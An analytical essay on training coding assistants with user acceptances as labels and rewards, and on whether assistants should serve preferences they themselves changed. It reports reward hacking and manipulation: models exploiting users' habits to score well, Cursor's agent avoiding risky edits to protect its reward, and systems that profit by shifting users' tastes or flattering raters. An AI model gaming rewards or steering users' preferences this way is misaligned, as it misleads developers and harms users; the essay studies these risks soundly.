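Hiding the suggestions separates what users do on their own from what they do when prompted, but each can have several causes. What people type unaided may reflect taste, habit or learning, as it may after a full withdrawal. The one-point difference between the last two rows could come from trust, automatic acceptance, or a taste for comprehensions among people who can't yet write them without help.

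The coin toss in the final weeks also helps distinguish a change of taste from greater trust in the assistant. The first group should accept more suggestions in both styles if it had only come to trust the assistant more, but more comprehensions and fewer loops if its taste had changed. However, eight weeks of correct comprehensions might lead people to trust the assistant's comprehensions in particular, which would look the same as a change of taste.

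Most users will also have changed before the test begins. If Ruth joined in month seven, the test could show how another eight weeks affected people like her, but not how the first six months had. People who already write comprehensions wherever they can could hardly use them more, so a small gap could mean that the assistant had changed their habits long before the test. Early use may matter a great deal. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), an analysis of chat logs, finds that people's earliest sessions with a language model strongly affected how they wrote to it later, even after allowing for lasting differences between users.

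A company could assign newcomers to groups before their first suggestion, then keep a small group on a fixed version for years. Facebook has done something similar with a group of users who got none of the changes it was testing, and Collis used that group for a nine-year experiment on ads in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*. But many people who are new to one assistant have already used another, and nearly all programmers now read code that AI helped to write.

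Programmers who work on the same code would also influence each other. If Ruth's assistant offers comprehensions and her colleague's offers loops, the colleague still reads Ruth's comprehensions, and his assistant uses them as context. Suppose the suggestions raise the first group's share of comprehensions by six points, and this influence raises the second group's share by two. The company would measure a gap of four points and underestimate the effect.

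Assigning whole teams to one style would reduce this leakage, but teammates resemble each other, so each additional teammate provides less information. With teams of ten and a correlation of 0.2 between teammates, the company would need about 2,500 users in each group instead of 900. Each style would still reach the other group through code that many teams share.

The test also has drawbacks for users. For eight weeks, some of them would get suggestions in a style they like less, and later they would lose a few suggestions altogether. When Microsoft deliberately worsened Bing's search results as an experiment, people at first worked harder to find what they needed, then gradually came back less often. Suggesting a working loop instead of a working comprehension should do far less damage. But a company couldn't reasonably run the same test on database queries, because one group would get unsafe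 ones. Even with harmless styles, the company would be trying to change how people write without being asked to, and some of the change might last.

No maker of a coding assistant appears to have published a test like this. Published experiments on Copilot and on JetBrains' filters compare how users behave while they have different versions, with no later period in which everyone gets the same one. Sigerson and colleagues list public experiments from Google, Facebook, Pinterest and Airbnb that tested single features for three months or more, none of which involves a coding assistant. Their list isn't exhaustive. Large platforms also run more than 10,000 experiments a year and never publish most of them, so a company may already have the answer for its own users.

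## Acceptance as a training target

Companies already use acceptances without such a test. Acceptances serve as labels for filters that decide which suggestions to show, as rewards for the models that write the suggestions, and as scores for deciding whether to release a new model. When Ruth presses Tab once, that acceptance can be used in all three ways.

### Labels for a filter

The filters that hide unpromising suggestions learn from rows like Ruth's, with the outcome as the label. By the time-saving formula that Mozannar and colleagues use, showing a suggestion is worthwhile only if the chance of acceptance is higher than

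(verifying time + waiting time) / (writing time after a rejection − editing time after an acceptance)

Say Ruth needs 3 seconds to check a comprehension, 20 seconds to write her own and 5 seconds to edit an accepted one. If she doesn't have to wait, the threshold is 3/(20 − 5), or 20%. Nobody can estimate these times well for each suggestion, so developers pick a fixed threshold. According to Jackson and colleagues, an outside programmer found in 2022 that Copilot calculated a score from 11 inputs, including whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, and showed nothing if the score was below 15%.

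Mozannar and colleagues trained their filter on two weeks of Copilot records from 535 programmers, who saw 168,807 suggestions. When the filter is confident enough, it decides whether to show a suggestion before Copilot generates one. Otherwise it also uses the suggestion's content. On past data, it could have hidden 25.3% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 94.7% of those. They had rejected 77.5% of all suggestions in the test data, so a filter that hid suggestions at random would have been right that often.

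A more aggressive setting would have hidden 52.9% of suggestions, and programmers had rejected 91.3% of those. Programmers accepted 22.5 of every 100 suggestions. The filter would have hidden 4.6 of those 22.5, leaving 17.9 acceptances among the 47.1 suggestions still shown, a rate of 38%. The acceptance rate would have risen by more than two-thirds, although the model wrote the same code and programmers would have lost a fifth of the suggestions they accepted. Mozannar and colleagues give a rate of 45.6%, which they expect to be too high. Their formula subtracts too few of the lost acceptances.

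JetBrains saw a similar pattern with live users. De Moor and colleagues report that filters raised the acceptance rate by 33% to 48%, depending on the programming language, while the share of code that came from suggestions fell by 10% to 14%. Each group had only 62 to 151 users, so the fall could be due to chance. Still, these figures give no evidence that people got more code they wanted.

Another filter relies heavily on each developer's history. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions*, used 66,239 records from 113 developers at a large technology company. Their filter predicted 97.3% of outcomes correctly, and 90.8% when it did not use the developer's acceptance rate over the previous week. Developers accepted about a tenth of the suggestions in the test data, so always predicting a rejection would have been right about 90%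 of the time. Jiang and colleagues see a "positive feedback loop" in which satisfied developers come to trust the tool, but lasting differences between developers would produce the same pattern.

Acceptance need not be the only label that counts as success. *A Transformer-Based Approach for Smart Invocation of Automatic Code Completion* (de Moor, van Deursen and Izadi, 2024) also counts suggestions that users asked for and then rejected. The user evidently wanted help at that moment, and a suggestion with the right function but the wrong arguments can still jog the user's memory. Including these cases should help a filter learn more about timing, but it doesn't show which style the user wanted.

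### Rewards for the model

A filter leaves the model as it was. Reinforcement learning changes the model itself, by making outputs that earned a high reward more likely. In a simplified version of the reward that Jackson and colleagues use at Cursor, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

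0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore does best by making a suggestion only when *p* is above 25%, and by choosing the suggestion with the highest *p*. The real reward also depends on a suggestion's size and on jumps to other places in the code.

Cursor trains the model in repeated rounds. The current model makes suggestions with some randomness, the editor records what users do with them, and the software adjusts the model towards the suggestions that received more reward. Cursor then releases the adjusted model before starting the next round, because the method needs users' reactions to the current model's suggestions. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

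The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a rate 28% higher. If people used the editor as much as before, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed (0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01). Users benefited from fewer interruptions, but they apparently didn't take more code from the assistant.

Anyone can now build a small version of this using RLinf's *Online RL for Code Completion Agent*, which explains how to connect a modified version of Continue, an open-source coding extension, to a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The software treats accepted suggestions as positive feedback and rejected ones as negative, and updates the model while the user works. It uses the user's key press directly as the reward, without a separate model of the user's preferences.

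The coding company Augment uses a broader range of behaviour. Dong (2024), in *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors*, describes training a reward model, which scores possible suggestions, on records that include the sequence of changes developers make to their code. Dong writes that this improved Augment's model as much as doubling its size or using ten times as much fine-tuning data, although the caption to the post's chart mentions only twice as much data. These are the company's own reported results on an internal benchmark. The post doesn't explain which behaviours count as approval, so it is hard to know how the reward model would score the suggestions Ruth accepts.

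Academic researchers mostly use rewards other than acceptance. The code completion methods covered in the survey *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (2026) use existing code as a reference, for example by rewarding a model for matching it. Most public evidence on acceptance as a reward therefore comes from the companies that use it.

### Deciding what to release

GitHub says the original Copilot was "optimized for the highest acceptance rate possible". It later concluded that this could favour large numbers of short, simple suggestions. Suppose an assistant has four lines of code to suggest, and each line has an independent 80% chance of being what the user wants. All four are right only 41% of the time. Offering them one at a time gives an acceptance rate of 80% for the same code, but the user has to make four decisions instead of one.

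Mozannar and colleagues tested for this bias. They took correct solutions to 164 Python problems, cut each one off at every possible point, and used a model trained on acceptances to predict which fragment users would be most likely to accept. When the model was given the first line of the solution, it scored a fragment from the first fifth of the remaining code highest in over 60 problems. In at least 40 problems, the highest-scoring fragment was a single token, which is a word or part of one. The model was trained only on Copilot's suggestions, which may have been short, and this could explain some of the bias.

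GitHub now also measures accepted-and-retained characters, the amount of suggested text that stays in the code. Its October 2025 custom model raised this by 20% and the acceptance rate by 12%. This target favours length, though, and an early version of the model learned to write overlong suggestions full of comments, so GitHub added a penalty for unnecessary comments.

Acceptance remains a common measure of progress. GitHub (2024) told customers who had trained custom models on their own code to track acceptance rates and "see how much it's improving". The Decoder's *GitHub will use Copilot interaction data to train AI models* reports that GitHub's chief product officer defended the plan to train on users' data by citing higher acceptance rates in tests with Microsoft employees' data. But if a company both trains and judges a model on acceptances, a model that has learned to exploit users'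 habits will score well.

### What learning adds to the problem

Under Cursor's simplified reward, the model gets 0.75 when Ruth accepts a comprehension, whether she studied it or pressed Tab without looking. Random lapses would largely cancel out over millions of suggestions, but the effect of habit doesn't, because habit favours whatever the assistant usually shows.

People who accept readily also supply more of the positive labels. Suppose two developers each see 1,000 suggestions, and one accepts 60% while the other accepts 15%. The first provides 600 of the 750 positive labels. If that developer accepts all styles equally often, and the assistant offers mostly comprehensions, most of those 600 labels will be for comprehensions. Giving each developer the same total weight would correct for how many suggestions they see, but not for how readily they accept them. The sample is also selective,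 because GitHub excludes from training both people who opt out and everyone on its Business and Enterprise plans.

A personalised filter can entrench habits it taught. The filter by Mozannar and colleagues takes the programmer's identity as an input, and de Moor and colleagues consider personalisation the easiest way to improve theirs. Suppose a filter with a 25% threshold estimates that Ruth would accept 70% of comprehensions and 20% of loops, so it hides every loop. If she later joins a team that prefers loops, she can't correct the estimate by accepting one, and she still sees comprehensions every day. The company could avoid this by showing her a few randomly chosen suggestions that the filter would have hidden.

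Customers who track acceptance rates over time, as GitHub advised, can also mistake growing trust for a better model. A test that randomly assigns users to the old or new model avoids this mistake, since both groups start with the same experience of using the assistant. But both groups learned their expectations and tastes from the old model, so a new model that writes in the same style has an advantage.

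### From 40% to 70%

Suppose 40% of users prefer comprehensions before they get the assistant, and 60% prefer loops. In the first week they accept only suggestions in the style they prefer. Under Cursor's simplified reward, the average reward is 0.40 − 0.25 = 0.15 for suggesting a comprehension and 0.60 − 0.25 = 0.35 for suggesting a loop, so the model should suggest loops.

For the next six months, the assistant suggests only comprehensions, perhaps because they are common in the code it learned from. Users now accept 70% of them, and the average reward is 0.45. A model trained on the whole log favours comprehensions, because its old estimate of the reward for loops is 0.35 and its new estimate for comprehensions is 0.45. If its developers read acceptance as preference, they will conclude that 70% of users want comprehensions.

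At least three different populations would produce that 70%:

| What happened to the 60% who preferred loops | Users who now prefer comprehensions | Comprehensions accepted | Loops they would accept if offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit: everyone now accepts half of the suggestions they don't prefer, in either style | 40% | 70% | 80% |
| Learned expectation: they accept half of the comprehensions because these have proved reliable | 40% | 70% | 60% |
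| Changed taste: half of them now prefer comprehensions | 70% | 70% | 30% |

The recent log contains only the third column, so training gives the same result in every case. If habit caused the rise, the company could get a higher acceptance rate by switching to loops, but it won't discover this unless it offers some. If users have come to trust comprehensions specifically, even offering both styles at random would mislead the company, because users would accept 70% of comprehensions and 60% of loops although most still prefer loops. The model is right about what users want now only if their taste has changed. Whether it should then give any weight to what they wanted before is a separate question.

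### The same engagement with opposite effects

Engagement can mislead a company even if nobody's taste changes. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, model a person scrolling through a feed. After each item, the person's deliberate side stays interested with probability *q*. While it is interested, each item brings value *v* but costs *W*, the value of whatever else the person could be doing. Their impulsive side wants another item with probability *p*, even after the deliberate side has had enough. Those extra items still cost *W* but bring nothing. On average,

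engagement = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Engagement is the number of items the person views. In both formulas, the first term covers the time while the deliberate side is interested and the second covers the time afterwards. With *v* = 3 and *W* = 1:

| Feed | q | p | Engagement | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| More interesting | 0.75 | 0 | 4 | 8 |
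| More compulsive | 0.5 | 2/3 | 4 | 2 |

Both changes double engagement, but one doubles utility and the other halves it. A company that sees only engagement can't tell which has happened, even if it wants its users to be happy. If it makes the original feed even more compulsive, engagement peaks at 6 when *p* reaches 0.8, where utility is zero. Above 0.8, visiting at all would leave the person worse off, so they quit.

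Compulsive content isn't always harmful in this model. If *v* rises with *p* as 3 + 2*p*, utility climbs from 4 to 5 as *p* rises to 0.5, then starts to fall.

The nearest equivalent in a code editor is a chain of edits, where each press of Tab brings up the next suggestion. A developer might accept six suggestions because all were needed, or because they kept pressing Tab after two useful ones. The comparison is imperfect because unwanted code stays in the file and can take up developers' time for years, and because a developer whose employer chose the assistant may be unable to quit. Kleinberg and colleagues also treat the deliberate side's preferences as fixed and as the person's real ones, so their model separates impulses from wants, but not wants the assistant taught from wants people already had.

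### Other signals

Companies could train on something other than acceptance, or combine it with other evidence. The alternatives deal with some causes of acceptance much better than others:

| Signal | Habit | Learned expectation | Changed taste |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained code | misses code that nobody rereads | exposes misplaced trust if the user finds the fault | no help |
| Later edits | same weakness, but an edit can show what the user wanted instead | same as retention | shows only the present taste |
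| Returning to the assistant | counts a lasting habit as value | reflects trust in the tool as a whole | no help |
| Early acceptances | strong, if the habit hasn't formed yet | new users may reject good code out of caution | close to the prior preference |
| Code typed without suggestions | removes automatic acceptance, but not habits of typing | removes trust in the suggestion | shows the present taste, or the earlier one if the code is old enough |
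| Asking users to compare versions | makes them look | strong if both versions are known to work | shows the present taste, unless they also learn how it arose |

Retention, meaning whether users keep the code they accept, is easy to add because the editor can check it automatically. But Ziegler and colleagues checked for at most ten minutes, and a fault in a comprehension that the user accepted without reading may take weeks to appear. If the company waits longer, it also counts changes made for other reasons, such as a new requirement. Where a loop and a comprehension both work, users have little reason to remove whichever one was suggested.

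A user's edit is more informative than an acceptance alone. If Ruth accepts a comprehension and then rewrites it as a loop, she has chosen between two finished versions. But most people won't bother to rewrite code that works, and a model can learn to avoid giving them anything to edit. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how this happened with Cursor's coding agent in 2026. Part of the agent's reward depended on the edits it made. It got no penalty for code it hadn't written, so it learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. The team noticed that the agent was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

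Return behaviour has the most developed theory. *System-2 Recommenders* (Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, 2024) assumes that each visit to a platform temporarily raises the chance of another, partly through impulse and partly because the visit was useful, and that the impulse fades faster. In the paper's main simulations, after one unit of time, the effect of impulse falls to about 2% of its original size and the effect of usefulness to 37%. Someone who comes back much later is therefore probably getting something of value.

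Agarwal and colleagues prove that a record of visits can separate the two effects if, among other conditions, the content is varied enough and doesn't depend on when the user visited before. If both effects faded at the same rate, the record would show only their sum. They tested the method on simulated users and deliberately left out long-term addictive behaviour. Ruth's habit has lasted for months, so the method would count it as usefulness. Her suggestions also depend on what she wrote in earlier sessions, and she opens her editor every morning because it is her job.

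Some companies would count such a habit as a success. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) describes an audio recommender that predicts how many days out of the next 60 a listener will return to a podcast, album or playlist. Its designers expect recommendations to satisfy people in the long run by helping them form listening habits. That may well be right for podcasts, but the number of return days doesn't show whether listeners value the routine.

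Giving more weight to early acceptances would move the model back towards users' prior preferences. In the example of the 40% and the 70%, equal weights would give 55%, which moves towards the original figure without reaching it. Early data also go out of date. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the strongest predictor of acceptance was the version of the editor, which they used as a rough proxy for the version of the model. A developer's first weeks may mostly show how they reacted to a model that has since been replaced. The weighting would also discount any real advantages of comprehensions that Ruth has since learned.

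Code that users write without suggestions involves no acceptance. The academic methods that reward a match with existing code can use it, but only code written before users had the assistant is free of its influence. To learn users' current preferences, a company could hide suggestions at random and record what users type.

Asking people what they prefer takes more of their time than recording what they accept. Before release, GitHub asks its own developers and some partners to compare models side by side and give their views on readability, trust and "taste". Dong argues that asking users to choose between two answers works in a chat but disrupts coding. That is a good reason not to ask often. The people who agree to answer may also differ from those who don't.

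### What acceptance still does well

Acceptance takes almost no effort to collect and arrives within seconds. At two hours per round, Cursor could complete 720 rounds of training before it had a 60-day measure of return. Developers also report feeling more productive when they accept more. Ziegler and colleagues matched 2,047 survey responses to usage records and found that acceptance rate predicted perceived productivity better than any other measure, including how much accepted code remained unchanged.

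But the correlation was only 0.24, so differences in acceptance rates account for about 6% of the differences in how productive people felt. The feeling can also be wrong. De Moor and colleagues cite an experiment with early-2025 tools in which developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower. METR's later figures point to a small gain instead, but the feeling is still an unreliable measure.

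The better argument for training on acceptance is that many suggestions fail for reasons unrelated to taste. They call a function that doesn't exist, repeat the line above, or appear while the user is busy with something else. Users reject many of these, and a model can learn a lot from those rejections even if users accept some suggestions automatically. Acceptance is a weaker signal when users choose between versions that both work, because habit and trust can decide the outcome.

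A company could therefore keep acceptance as its main reward and use a small number of direct comparisons to check what the model has learned about style. Cursor's model handles over 400 million requests a day, so asking for a comparison after one in a million would produce up to 400 answers a day. With 100 answers, the margin of error would be about ten percentage points, which is small enough to tell whether 40% or 70% of the people who answer prefer comprehensions.

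## Which preferences should count once the assistant has changed them

Suppose the company asks for these comparisons and finds that 70% of its users now prefer comprehensions, while a randomised test shows that only 40% would have preferred them without the suggestions. The company knows what caused the change but still has to decide whether the next model should mostly suggest comprehensions, as users want today, or loops, as they would otherwise have wanted.

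The answer may depend on what the assistant taught. Ruth also maintains a program that sends invoices. She used to let any error stop the program so that she could find the cause, but her assistant keeps suggesting this:

```python
try:
    send_invoice(customer)
except Exception:
    pass
```

If an invoice fails to go out, the program carries on and reports nothing. After six months Ruth prefers code like this, because her programs hardly ever crash. Some customers never get their invoices, and she loses days tracing the missing payments. In her log, acceptances rose as much for this code as for comprehensions, and she may like both equally.

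### Going back to what users wanted before

The company could serve the preferences users had before the assistant changed them, so that it never benefits from a change it caused. Ruth's old code shows that she let errors stop the program, so this policy would protect her from code that hides them. But the assistant would also have to stop suggesting comprehensions, even though she has learned to read them and found that they suit her. By the same rule, a music teacher would have to keep playing pupils the songs they liked before their first lesson.

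Some earlier preferences should count more than others. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes Alice, who tells her AI assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food and later asks it to order some. Alice presumably made the first request because she expected to be tempted. Ruth had no such purpose when she wrote loops. If she had put "never hide an error" in her team's instruction file, that would be a commitment like Alice's, and the company would have more reason to honor it.

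### Taking users as they are now

People pick up tastes from teachers, colleagues and books, and nobody asks them to justify where a taste came from. If the company overrode Ruth's liking for comprehensions because software had caused it, the company would be replacing her judgment with its own, which is hard to defend when both versions of the code work.

Serving present preferences rewards a system for making people easier to satisfy. Jon Elster used the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides they are sour to introduce a related problem, adaptive preferences, which people adjust to fit what they can get. The fox stopped wanting the grapes because he couldn't have them, so his indifference can hardly justify keeping them from him, even if doing so no longer seems to harm him. Similarly, if Ruth stops wanting loops because the assistant never offers them, her acceptance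 of comprehensions doesn't justify never offering loops.

In *Adaptive preferences and women's options* (2001), the philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She defends a list of central human capabilities, many of which people have historically preferred to deny to women. Critics reply that people in deprived conditions often don't prefer those conditions and would choose something better if they knew about it and had the option.

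The two views suggest different remedies for Ruth. If she likes the error-hiding code only because she doesn't know about the missing invoices, the company can show her the failures and let her choose. If she would keep the code anyway, the company needs a standard other than her preferences to justify refusing it. Such a standard is easy to find for missing invoices, but a list of essentials is unlikely to settle the choice between loops and comprehensions.

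How a preference formed may matter as well as what it is for. *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022) cites Colburn's argument that unconscious influence interferes with autonomy because people can't correctly understand why they have the resulting preference. On this view, Ruth's taste for comprehensions is suspect if she absorbed it without noticing, but fine if she compared the two styles. Many induced preferences would then be suspect, since most people in the autocomplete experiments denied that the suggestions had influenced them.

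### Asking what users endorse

The company could instead show Ruth how her preferences arose and what the alternatives are, then serve whatever she still wants. This handles both cases well, because she would probably keep comprehensions for simple filters and drop the code that hides errors once she saw a list of unsent invoices.

*A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) also requires that people still be able to revise what they endorse. An AI system can act on someone's stated goal while gradually making them less able to change it. Ruth might sincerely endorse comprehensions while a filter hides every loop that could change her mind.

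But endorsement can be shaped too. Somebody has to decide which alternatives to show Ruth and how to describe them, and after six months she would judge them with tastes the assistant helped form. There is also no neutral way to choose the conditions under which she judges. Ideal preferences are usually defined as what people would want with full information, time to think and no pressure. Franklin and colleagues point out that this definition favours calm reflection, while some people feel their true preferences emerge in more emotional moments.

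Endorsement is also hard to get, because Ruth has picked up far more preferences from her assistant than the company could ask her to review.

### Whether there was a preference to recover

Any plan to restore Ruth's prior preference assumes she had one. The psychologist Paul Slovic argued in 1995 that people often construct a preference when someone asks for it. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews evidence that people express different preferences depending on whether they choose between options, rate them or price them. People also favour a medical treatment more when they hear how many patients survive than when they hear how many die, even when the probabilities are identical. In week one, Ruth might have picked the loop if asked which version was easier to debug and the comprehension if asked which looked cleaner.

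Some preferences are more stable than this. In *PRISM-X* (2026), 488 of 530 people (92%) who were shown what they had written about 22 months earlier on how an AI should behave agreed that it still represented their preferences. People may have found it easy to agree with their own words, and broad principles are probably steadier than tastes in code. But Kanwal and Tran also report that choosing something changes people's preferences mostly when those preferences were weak or uncertain. Ruth had written loops for years, so she is more likely to have had a settled preference than someone drawing their first histogram.

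Even if she had no fixed preference beforehand, the company can still compare two ways of making suggestions, as in the randomised test of loops against comprehensions. Suppose the company ends the test by asking both groups the same question, and 45% of the group offered loops and 60% of the group offered comprehensions pick the comprehension. The difference in suggestions caused that 15-point gap. Another wording of the question might produce 30% and 45%, which changes both percentages but leaves the gap the same. If the gap also changed with the wording, the company would have to report a separate effect for each question.

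### Experience that teaches and experience that misleads

People may also have settled tastes they don't yet know. *How do you know you won't like it if you've (never) tried* (Della Lena, Muscillo and Pin, 2026) models a consumer who tries combinations of goods or features, notices whether each experience was better or worse than expected, and revises her estimates of what she likes. Her satisfaction each time is the sum of the features' true values, a known baseline and random noise.

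Suppose Ruth misjudges two features of the suggestions she accepts:

| Feature | Her estimate | True value to her |
|---|---|---|
| Getting a comprehension instead of a loop | 3 | 1 |
| Not having to type the code | 2 | 4 |

When she accepts a comprehension, she expects a value of 5 and, on average, gets 5. Her two mistakes cancel out, so she has no reason to correct either, however many comprehensions she accepts. If the assistant offers her a finished loop, she expects 2 and gets 4. She then raises her estimate of how much she values not having to type. She also lowers her estimate of how much she values comprehensions, because she can now credit some of her earlier satisfaction to the saved typing.

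Della Lena and colleagues prove that the consumer learns her true tastes in the long run only if her experiences keep varying in every respect. She learns fastest by trying each feature separately and equally often. A seller who doesn't know what she has misjudged can slow her learning most by repeating the most common combinations of features. In one version of the model, a monopolist who expects customers to be disappointed also earns the most this way. A monopolist who expects them to be pleasantly surprised earns more by breaking up the usual combinations.

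This is a reason to offer Ruth an occasional loop even if she seems happy. It also weakens the argument that inconsistent answers show people have no real preferences, since a consumer in this model can change her answers while still discovering a fixed taste. But the model can't represent a suggestion that gives Ruth a new taste, because it assumes that true tastes never change. It also assumes that she feels the full value of each experience at once, whereas the error-hiding code pleases her immediately and causes her problems weeks later.

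### How training can reward a change in taste

To study tastes that change, Carroll and colleagues extend the Markov decision process, the standard model of a system that acts step by step. The standard version has situations, actions, rules for what happens next, and one reward function that scores every step. The extended version adds the person's changing "cognitive state", which covers preferences, beliefs and moods. Each cognitive state has its own reward function, and the system's actions can move the person from one cognitive state to another. The designer then has to choose which of the person's reward functions should score each step.

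This example applies that choice to Ruth, using invented values measured relative to getting no suggestions. Suppose the assistant suggests either comprehensions or error-hiding code, keeps to the same kind for all six months, and gives her a lasting new taste for it after one month.

| Suggestions | Monthly value, original taste | Monthly value, new taste | Six-month total by taste at the time | Total by original taste | Total by final taste |
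|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loops | 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Comprehensions | 1 | 4 | 21 | 6 | 24 |
| Code that reports errors | 2 | 1 | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Code that hides errors | −3 | 4 | 17 | −18 | 24 |

A system that maximises value by Ruth's taste at each moment will choose comprehensions and error-hiding code. The error-hiding code brings it a loss in the first month, but it is ahead from the fourth month on. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for simple settings with two tastes and an irreversible change. A system that plans far enough ahead will always cause the change if the new taste allows a higher average reward than the system could get without it. They think recommender systems trained on long-term engagement come close to maximising value in this way, because each click reflects the user's taste at that moment.

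Planning over a shorter period removes some of these incentives but not all. Clickbait earns a click at once and only later makes users distrust the recommendations, so a system that plans only for the short term will choose it. Rewarding each acceptance separately, as in the simplified Cursor reward, gives a model no incentive to plan a change in Ruth's taste. But a company that chooses between models by comparing six months of acceptances could still end up favouring the one that changed her taste most.

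Scoring by the original taste looks safer, and in the table it selects loops and code that reports errors. But if Ruth already liked hiding errors when she signed up, the system would maintain that preference and try to steer her back to it if she began to change her mind. Asking her again later might not help, because she would repeat the preference the system had maintained.

This objective can also lead an assistant to change people's tastes. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man longs to become a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there.

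### Eight objectives compared

They compare eight objectives in all:

| Objective | Whose judgment counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the user at each moment | rewards making users easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | the user at the end | ignores everything the user objected to earlier |
| Initial reward | the user at the start | can lock in the starting preference |
| Natural shifts | the user as they would have developed without the system | gives up on helping users develop better preferences |
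| Constrained real-time reward | the user at each moment, if the system leaves the development of tastes unchanged | often allows only inaction |
| Myopic reward | the user now, looking one step ahead | makes the system less capable and can still reward influence |
| Privileged reward | one version of the user, chosen as correct | somebody has to choose it |
| ParetoUD | every version of the user that the system could bring about | often allows only inaction |

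Carroll and colleagues conclude that each objective either risks undesirable influence or is too cautious to be practical. They link the final reward objective to the usual way of training chatbots on people's ratings. Because people rate an answer after reading it, flattery and persuasion can earn higher ratings.

ParetoUD, their own proposal, accepts a system only if every version of the user rates it at least as highly as having no system. It then rules out any accepted system if another accepted system is better for some version of the user and worse for none. This gives sensible answers with Ruth's numbers. Loops and comprehensions are both allowed because she rates them above no suggestions under both of her tastes. The error-hiding code is ruled out because she rates it below no suggestions under her original taste.

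But that depends on the original Ruth having mildly liked comprehensions. If she had at first found them unreadable and rated them −3, the two cases would have identical numbers, and ParetoUD would reject both.

Carroll and colleagues make the same point with two other stories. In one, an AI turns Bob into a conspiracy theorist, and in the other, it nudges Diana to get off the couch and exercise. Both people dislike the influence beforehand and want it afterwards. The numbers representing their preferences are exactly the same in both stories, so no rule based on those numbers alone can permit one influence and forbid the other.

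The totals are also meaningful only if Ruth's earlier and later ratings are on the same scale. The earlier Ruth could block the error-hiding code by rating it −30 instead of −3, and the later Ruth could counter by rating it 40 instead of 4. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people generally manage, without a theory, to help friends whose preferences change.

### Asking users how they want to change

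Diana and Bob may differ in what each wants to become. Ashton and Franklin (2022) argue in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* that a system needs to know what people want their preferences to be. Someone can enjoy a film and wish they didn't, and one of the researchers dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People also care how their preferences change. They may welcome a taste they acquired through study but resent the same taste if someone manipulated them into it.

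They object to penalising a recommender for departing from "safe shifts" because the user might welcome the change. They propose that a recommender ask for consent before showing something likely to change a user's preferences, much as film classifications warn viewers about content. It could also show users its estimate of their preferences and let them correct it.

When Ruth installs the assistant, it could ask whether she wants it to introduce unfamiliar styles. She might agree to that but refuse anything that hides errors. She would have answered before the suggestions began, and her answers would separate the two cases even if the numbers were identical. Ashton and Franklin also say that such preferences are more stable than ordinary ones.

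Informed consent, though, requires telling new users how six months of suggestions will change them, which nobody can yet do. Asking for consent before each suggestion would take longer than reading the suggestion. Ashton and Franklin concede that a recommender could also change what users want to prefer, and then change their preferences with their approval. For example, if the assistant kept describing error-hiding code as "resilient", Ruth might come to want to be a programmer whose programs never crash. Franklin and colleagues also caution that a weak wish about one's own preferences shouldn't automatically override a strong ordinary preference.

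### A limit on influence

Kanwal and Tran propose limiting how far a system can move people, whether or not they asked to be moved. At each time *t*,

gap(t) = distance between average preferences with the system and with a baseline

The sum of the gaps over the period must stay within a budget, and no single gap may exceed a cap. If the designer can't observe preferences directly, they can compare what people choose in a fixed situation. A coding company could estimate the gaps with a randomised test. If the assistant raised the share of comprehensions by 2, 4 and 6 percentage points in three successive months, the total of 12 would exceed a budget of 10, and the third month's gap would exceed a cap of 5.

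Kanwal and Tran describe the cap as a limit on the speed of change, but their formula limits only the size of the gap, so it would allow an overnight jump of 5 points. Averages can also hide influence. If half the users moved towards comprehensions and the other half moved away by the same amount, the gap would be zero.

Almost any teaching counts as influence if the baseline is having no assistant, but the same teaching might count as normal if the baseline is a colleague who reviews Ruth's code. Kanwal and Tran suggest a human tutor as a possible baseline in education. They accept that a baseline of no intervention doesn't suit cases such as addiction, where people's existing preferences already harm them. A strict budget would also stop an assistant from teaching safer habits to a developer who builds insecure database queries.

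The budget treats a shift towards comprehensions the same as an equal shift towards hidden errors. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other constraints, including one that requires people to be reasonably satisfied when they look back at the end of the period. That wouldn't protect Ruth from the error-hiding code, because she would judge it by the preferences it had given her.

A constraint that better suits Ruth's case is that a system must not increase factual errors in the beliefs behind a preference. She likes the error-hiding code partly because she thinks the invoices are going out. The assistant could warn her that the code hides failures and offer a version that counts them. If she still preferred to hide errors in a small script that only she uses, the company would have little reason to object. But in the invoicing program, her customers' interests count too, whichever of her preferences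 the company serves.
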